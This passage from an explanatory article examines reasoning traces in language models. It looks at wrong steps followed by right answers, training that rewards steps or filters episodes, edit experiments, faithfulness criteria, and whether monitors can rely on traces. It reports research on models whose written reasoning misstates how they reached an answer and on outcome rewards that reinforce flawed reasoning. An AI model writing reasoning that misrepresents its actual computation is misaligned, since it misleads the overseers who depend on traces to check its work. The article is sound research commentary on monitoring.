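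The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards, using problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. With enough attempts, the original model matched or overtook the trained one on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K, even at 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had none on a set with many physics questions.

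They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that had valid reasoning. This share rose steadily but slowly from the start. The rise fits the lower rate of shortcuts in reasoning models on Putnam problems. After 180 training steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

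All of these results depend on an automatic grader, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, and the trained model scored well even when a solution had to pass every check. They also reviewed some of the grader's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, but they don't report in the main text how often the grader agreed with people.

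Repeated checks reduce random errors but not consistent ones. If the grader tends to reject valid but brief solutions, for example, a model that writes fuller solutions will score better without reasoning any better. Wrongly accepted solutions are less likely to explain the gap, because they would mostly help the original model, which often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. With 50 such answers and a 5 percent chance of accepting each, the grader would accept at least one 92 percent of the time.

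### Rewarding steps

The obvious remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer, using a process reward model, which is a language model trained to score individual steps. In the pens example, it should penalise "12 × 15 = 170" in all three attempts that contain it, including the one with the right answer.

The usefulness of such a reward depends on how accurate its scorer is. Mang and colleagues tested how well one process reward model could detect flawed solutions with right answers. It reached an F1 score of about 0.38, where 1 would mean finding every flawed solution without any false alarms. A general model given a list of common flaws scored 0.55, and their own method scored 0.69.

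Mang and colleagues replaced the general scorer with a marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to mark solutions out of ten using them. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, once with an outcome reward and once with these marks as the reward.

The model trained with rubrics had an estimated 62.6 percent chance of reaching the right answer with accepted reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, compared with 26.7 percent for the outcome-trained model. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

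One of their examples shows this change. A point moves by a fixed rule six times and ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The outcome-trained model undid the rule only twice but labelled the result as the starting point. The answer happened to be right because applying the rule twice always returns a point to where it was. The rubric-trained model proved this and used it to get the answer.

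It then checked its answer by applying the rule six times, but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) for one point. The next point, (−7, −1), is correct, but applying the rule to (7, 1) would give (−7, 1). The better solution therefore contains an unacknowledged correction, although the answer doesn't depend on it.

The drop in miracle steps may overstate the improvement. These counts left out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, and training on rubric marks could make such solutions more common. The trained scorer also missed flaws, since 17.6 percent of the solutions it scored ten out of ten were flawed.

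People also judged a sample of right answers from both models and found a much smaller difference. They found flaws in 153 of 457 right answers from the rubric-trained model (33 percent) and 152 of 403 from the outcome-trained one (38 percent). That gap could be due to chance. The flaws may have become less serious, but these labels don't show that they became much rarer among right answers.

### Leaving out suspicious episodes

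Another approach keeps the outcome reward but removes some attempts before the model learns from them. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, do this by comparing gradients. A gradient describes how training on a piece of text would change each of the network's parameters. For every training episode, meaning one attempt and its reward, they calculate

$$\text{score} = g_{\text{episode}} \cdot g_{\text{reference}},$$

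where the second gradient comes from a set of reference solutions. A positive score means that learning from the episode should also make the reference solutions more likely. The method drops episodes with a negative score and gives more weight to those with a high one.

This improved accuracy in most tests on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, got 68.3 percent of its GSM8K attempts right, compared with 55.7 percent after ordinary training with PPO, another reinforcement learning method. Adding a process reward model to ordinary training gave the smallest model similar results in mathematics but didn't work on physics or everyday reasoning questions.

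The dropped episodes also contained more flaws. GPT-4o labelled the mathematics episodes that had right answers, and people agreed with 93 of 100 labels they checked. For the smallest model, Rho-1B, 9.1 percent of dropped episodes used false logic, compared with 3.6 percent of those kept. For LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 2.1 and 0.8 percent.

Several of the published examples of false logic are silent corrections. In one problem, angle A of a triangle is 60 degrees and B is twice C. The model doubles the wrong angle and gets B = 120. It then writes 180 − 60 − 120 = 40 for C, although the subtraction gives 0, and doubles 40 to get the correct answer, B = 80. Dziri and colleagues would call the 40 a restoration error.

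In another example, 20 students buy tickets at $6 each and 12 adults buy tickets at $8 each. The model writes that the students' tickets cost "$24" because 20 × 6 = 120, and that the total is "$110" because 120 + 96 = 216. The correct total is $216. Both times, the model states a wrong result and then shows the calculation that gives the right one, so a reader can see where the final answer came from.

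The most common label, "reasoning shortcut", is less informative because it includes solutions that are merely short. It applied to 27.3 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's dropped episodes and 11.4 percent of those kept. One example validly reasons that there are 3 dogs for every 2 cats, so 14 cats means 21 dogs. The filter may partly select for explicit, step-by-step writing like that of the reference solutions.

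Shu and colleagues also used an implied-answer test, but only on wrong answers. The implied answer, which GPT-4o worked out, differed from the model's answer in at most about 3 percent of mathematics episodes. Running the same test on right answers would have given a count of possible silent corrections. The researchers also examined only training episodes, so they don't show whether the finished models write fewer flawed traces.

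### Rewarding the text or the computation

A grader that scores steps reads only the text. Suppose two networks write "12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 30 = 150", but one uses the 180 to get 150, while the other retrieves 150 from memory and writes steps that lead to it. The grader gives both full marks. CoT-Pass@K has the same limit, because it measures whether the reasoning is valid, not whether it is faithful to how the network got the answer.

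Rewarding steps could still make traces more faithful indirectly. On new problems, a network can't reliably write correct intermediate results unless it computes them. Once a result is written, using it is probably easier than maintaining a separate hidden calculation. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved far more of the long-corridor mazes when it had learned to write correct traces. But nobody altered those traces to check whether the model's path depended on them.

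The reward could also teach a model to write correct steps without changing how it gets the answer. A model that remembers the answer 150 would learn to write 180 before it instead of 170. The answer would still come from memory, but its traces would no longer contain silent corrections as evidence of this.

Planting errors could help distinguish these outcomes. Researchers could test a model before and after step-level training by changing 180 to 170 in its traces and counting how often it carries the error through to 140, corrects it openly, or gives the correct answer of 150 without comment. If silent recoveries became rarer after training and the other two responses more common, the written steps would probably have gained influence over the answer. Neither Mang and colleagues nor Shu and colleagues report such a test.

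## What a right answer after a wrong step proves about its origin

Suppose a model solves the pens problem by writing "12 × 15 = 170. Given away: 30. Answer: 150." It is tempting to conclude that the model ignored its own reasoning. The argument for this is a proof by contradiction, which is also how Arcuschin and colleagues describe their method:

1. Assume that the model got its answer by following the written steps and doing nothing else.
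2. Following the steps gives 170 − 30 = 140.
3. The model answered 150.
4. So the assumption is false, and something that isn't in the text contributed to the answer.

When the reasoning takes an illogical shortcut, the written steps don't lead to any answer. For example, Claude's one failed attempt at n = 2 doesn't imply that n = 1, so something unwritten, perhaps only a guess, must have contributed to its answer.

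The proof works only if the reader has correctly worked out what answer the wrong step implies. GPT-4o's "y = 2 × y" contradicts its answer only if one takes the equation literally. The false rule for infinite sums in the 2015 Putnam problem does lead to 17/21 if one applies it throughout.

It also assumes that the model wouldn't slip while following the steps. A model that took 170 from the text but misread 30 as 20 would also answer 150. Such a slip is technically unwritten, but people don't mean a slip when they say that a model knew the answer all along.

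The proof doesn't depend on 150 being correct, since an answer of 165 would contradict the steps just as well. But a correct answer is less likely to be a slip. Few slips would give 150, while a model that has the right product should give it nearly every time.

One could test this by also counting the wrong answers that don't follow from their traces. If slips explained most silent corrections, these should be far more common than right answers that don't follow from their traces. Arcuschin and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they discarded all wrong answers at the start. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against using correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones.

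### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from a silent correction:

- The model didn't use the written value in the way the text describes.
- The trace is incomplete.
- The model computed the answer independently of the trace.

The contradiction shows that the model departed from at least one written value, but not which one. In the pens trace, it was probably the 170, but it could have been the 30. The 170 may also have had some other effect, such as prompting the model to redo the multiplication.

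Under the same conditions, the trace must be incomplete, but this is a weak conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation of a model is an approximation and so loses information. One can therefore nearly always find a case where the explanation and the model differ, and they call collecting such cases unproductive. A silent correction is more informative than most because it identifies a particular gap. If the model didn't slip, the trace is missing the source of the correct product.

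A right answer after a wrong step doesn't prove that the model reached it independently of the trace. The model may have taken the 30 from the trace, or the plan to multiply and then subtract. It may also have computed 180 in its hidden states because it had just written "12 × 15 =", in which case it worked out the right value on the same line as the mistake.

Some evidence suggests that models compute intermediate values as they write. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines a study of problems with an intermediate value and a final answer. In that study, a probe read the intermediate value with 50.5 percent accuracy before the model started reasoning and with 95 to 100 percent accuracy during the reasoning. The re-examination found no evidence that the value was present before the reasoning, though one of its tests was inconclusive.

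Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model already had its final answer before it began to write. A silent correction can't show that the reasoning was post-hoc, because the model could have arrived at the right value at any point up to the answer.

### Changing a second number

A further edit could show how much of the trace the model was using, though this example is hypothetical and no one has reported such an experiment. The edit would change "Given away: 30" to "Given away: 50" in the trace and leave the wrong 170 in place, while the 30 in the question would stay the same. The model would then write the answer again.

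| | Uses the written 50 | Uses 30 from the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the written 170** | 170 − 50 = 120 | 170 − 30 = 140 |
| **Uses the correct 180** | 180 − 50 = 130 | 180 − 30 = 150 |

A model that answers 120 takes both values from the text, one that answers 130 takes only the second, one that answers 140 takes only the first, and one that answers 150 takes neither.

We have to choose the new number carefully. If we changed the 30 to 40, both 170 − 30 and 180 − 40 would give 140, so we couldn't tell which one the model had computed. If we changed it to 20, a model that followed the text exactly would get 150, and so would one that ignored both written values.

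A model that would answer 130 here and one that would answer 150 both give 150 on the original trace. Both silently correct the 170, but only the first relies on the written text for the number of pens given away, so a silent correction alone can't establish that a model's answer is independent of its written reasoning.

An answer of 130 would be good evidence that the written 50 influenced the result. An answer of 150 is harder to interpret, because the model may never have used the trace's numbers, or it may have relied on the written 30 until the edit made the trace contradict the question. Barez and colleagues raise a similar problem with edited traces in general. A model may behave differently because the edited text is unlike anything it would write, rather than because the altered step mattered.

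Researchers have also described a "Hydra effect", in which a network compensates for a blocked route by using another. The answer can then stay the same even if the model had originally used the blocked route.

This also complicates attempts to measure independence directly. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compares the effect of interfering with hidden states over the trace, $\Delta_{\text{trace}}$, with the effect of a control intervention, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Apart from a lower limit on the denominator, its index is

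$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

The method defines "bypass" as 1 − CMI. When both interventions have tiny effects, it sets CMI to 0 to avoid dividing noise by noise, so bypass becomes 1. A score of complete bypass can therefore mean only that neither intervention had much effect.

*Breaking the Chain* reports the closest real experiment to the two-by-two test. It uses tasks in which each edit to the written steps implies exactly one new answer. In one task, models traced the values of variables through a short program, then gave the program's output. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave an answer that followed from its own written values in 74 percent of cases. After the researchers edited a value, its answer followed from the edited trace in only 17 percent.

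When grading chemistry answers, the same model gave a score that followed from its written checklist in 83 percent of cases, both before and after the edits. A model can work out a program's output from the program itself, but models did badly at the chemistry scores with or without a checklist, so they had little besides the checklist to base a score on. How much a model relies on what it has written evidently depends on whether it can reach the answer another way.

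### Four criteria for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues define a faithful trace as one that gives a correct causal account of the computation behind the answer. It doesn't have to mention every operation in the network, only the causally important ones. They break this down into four criteria, which apply to the pens trace as follows:

| Criterion | What it requires | The pens trace |
|---|---|---|
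| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Fails, if 170 and 180 would both lead to 150 |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the reasoning | May hold |
| Completeness | The trace discloses every critical cause | Fails, because the source of the right product is missing |
| Soundness | The reasoning is correct by normal standards | Fails, because 12 × 15 isn't 170 |

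Relevance and dependence are separate conditions, so a trace can fail one and meet the other. To test relevance, Barez and colleagues suggest replacing a statement with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. Dependence fails when the real reasons for an answer are outside the trace, as when a model copies a wrong total from a hint in the question and presents it as the result of its own addition.

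They hold that a silent correction doesn't necessarily violate causal dependence. They argue that calculating the third side in their triangle example is still "scaffolding for the conclusion", even though the result is wrong. The perimeter requires a third side, and the faulty step is where the model begins to calculate it. In the pens trace, "12 × 15 =" could likewise prompt the network to compute the product, whatever number it then writes.

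They don't report a test of this idea, but one could test it by editing the step. If the step is scaffolding, changing its result from 170 to 160 should rarely affect the answer, while deleting the whole multiplication should make wrong answers more common. If the model isn't using the step at all, neither edit should matter much. The arithmetic in the pens problem is so easy that the answer would probably stay at 150 after either edit, so the test would need problems that the model can't solve without writing.

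The soundness criterion is a poor guide to where an answer came from. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness isn't strictly required for faithfulness, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. Yet they call all four criteria "jointly necessary", which would make an accurate record of a model's mistake unfaithful. Their argument about silent correction doesn't need soundness, because it relies on the written reasoning leaving out where the right value came from, which is a failure of completeness.

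### Consistent text and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness. The tests change some text and check whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other, without looking at how the network produced them. A model's explanation and answer could agree even if different internal processes produced them.

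In one example, a model writes 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. An experimenter changes the 6 to an 8, the model still answers 6, and the test labels the model unfaithful. But if the model didn't need the trace to work out 3!, we can't tell from the result whether it was being faithful to the trace or to the question.

The objection weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than the evidence from a failed one. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If it is necessary, a trace that implies 140 but ends in 150 is not a full account of how the model got its answer. If the trace had implied 150, we would have learned very little, because in the program-tracing task in *Breaking the Chain*, most of the model's outputs agreed with its trace until somebody edited the trace.

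The objection does rule out using the failure as evidence of how the network produced the answer. We can't tell from the mismatch between 140 and 150 whether the model retrieved 180, recomputed it or guessed. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this limit and say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that researchers often test whether the question affects the answer only through the trace. A trace can fail this test and still be accurate. On an easy problem, the network may work out the solution internally, then use it both to write the trace and to give the answer. The trace would then report the reasoning without causing the answer.

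A silent correction fits this picture if the network computed 180 and used it to get 150, but wrote 170 instead of 180. The trace would then be a transcript with one wrong number.

The essay also has an argument against planted errors. In its example, a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets go just before you name the main language of Paris. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the experimenter records you as unfaithful to your own explanation.

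This argument is weaker when nobody has edited the trace, because the model produced the false statement itself. It still applies if the 170 came from an unlucky random draw, but not if the network computed 170.

### When an incomplete trace is still useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers often mistake incomplete reasoning traces for unfaithful ones. Their paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replies to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. It looks at experiments that add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the hint, its trace counts as unfaithful under the usual test.

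To find out whether such a trace still matters, they measured two effects on the probability $p$ of the hinted answer. Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the trace the model writes for it, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ are the question and trace with the hint:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the old question and swapping in the trace written under the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces passed on some of the hint's influence even though they did not mention the hint.

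The direct effect was often about as large as the effect through the trace. It was larger for Gemma-3-4B on two sets of questions and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. An answer can therefore depend partly on the trace and partly on computation that bypasses it, so its independence from the trace is often a matter of degree. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) likewise reports that certain internal features had similar effects on answers with and without written reasoning.

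Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the models repeatedly, reasoning that if the traces were just incomplete, some of them should mention the hint. Over 16 attempts, the chance of mentioning the professor at least once was close to 90 percent for Gemma but below 50 percent for the other two models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or in black squares that marked the answer. The exact rates are doubtful because the automatic grader used to detect mentions had only 36 percent precision and 31 percent recall.

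This defence covers only part of the problem with a silent correction. A trace that leaves out a hint may contain nothing false, but the pens trace includes a wrong product as well as leaving out the source of the right one, so a reader who trusts it will believe something untrue about the calculation. Repeated sampling would still be useful here. If a model often continued from the 170 with "No, that should be 180", the silent versions would look more like shortened reports of a correction that the model can put into words.

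For some purposes, an incomplete trace is enough. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models. Someone who only wants to know whether the model multiplied before subtracting can probably learn that from the pens trace, despite the 170.

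### Discounting an answer or certifying it

Based on their results, Arcuschin and colleagues think a trace is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one, because it may leave out crucial parts of how the model reached its decision. Silent corrections complicate this advice because the trace contains a real mistake but the answer is right, so a reader who rejected every answer that follows a wrong step would reject 150.

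A rule that rejects every answer with a wrong step behind it loses the largest share of right answers on hard problems. In the hardest set that Zheng and colleagues examined, 51.8 percent of right answers had a wrong step behind them. Suppose that a model answers 400 out of 1,000 olympiad problems correctly (an invented figure), that every wrong answer has a wrong step behind it, and that the grader finds all the wrong steps. The rule would reject all 600 wrong answers and about 207 of the right ones. About three quarters of the rejected answers would be wrong, so discounting them would be reasonable on average, but the rule would also reject more than half of the right answers.

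Once the reader knows that the 170 is wrong, an answer that doesn't match the trace is more likely to be right than one that does. An answer of 140 follows from the wrong product, so it must be wrong too, whereas 150 doesn't follow from it and might be right. A monitoring system that marked down every mismatch would therefore mark down the 150 and not the 140. But when the written steps are all correct, an answer that doesn't follow from them is wrong.

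Barez and colleagues call a silently corrected trace "partially useful" because the answer is correct even if the written reasoning isn't. That is true, but of limited help to someone reading the trace to check whether the answer is correct.

A valid derivation still proves its conclusion, whatever the model did internally. A reader who has checked every step therefore knows that the answer is right, even if the model only remembered it. But the written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the model will get the next problem right.

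The danger is greater where a reader can't check every step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The explanation may help a doctor verify this diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error that would be apparent only from how the model actually chose the diagnosis.

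Discounting also has a weakness when a system generates thousands of solutions and picks the best. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that polished but incorrect reasoning can come to dominate such a pool. A filter for visible mistakes would make this worse if it removed the pens trace, which reached the right answer, and kept a solution that reached a wrong answer through a less obvious error.

Because of the 170, it would be better to stop counting the trace as support for the answer and to check the answer another way. For the pens problem, that means redoing one multiplication. For a competition problem, it may mean finding a new proof, and until someone does, the answer has no more support than it would have without a trace.
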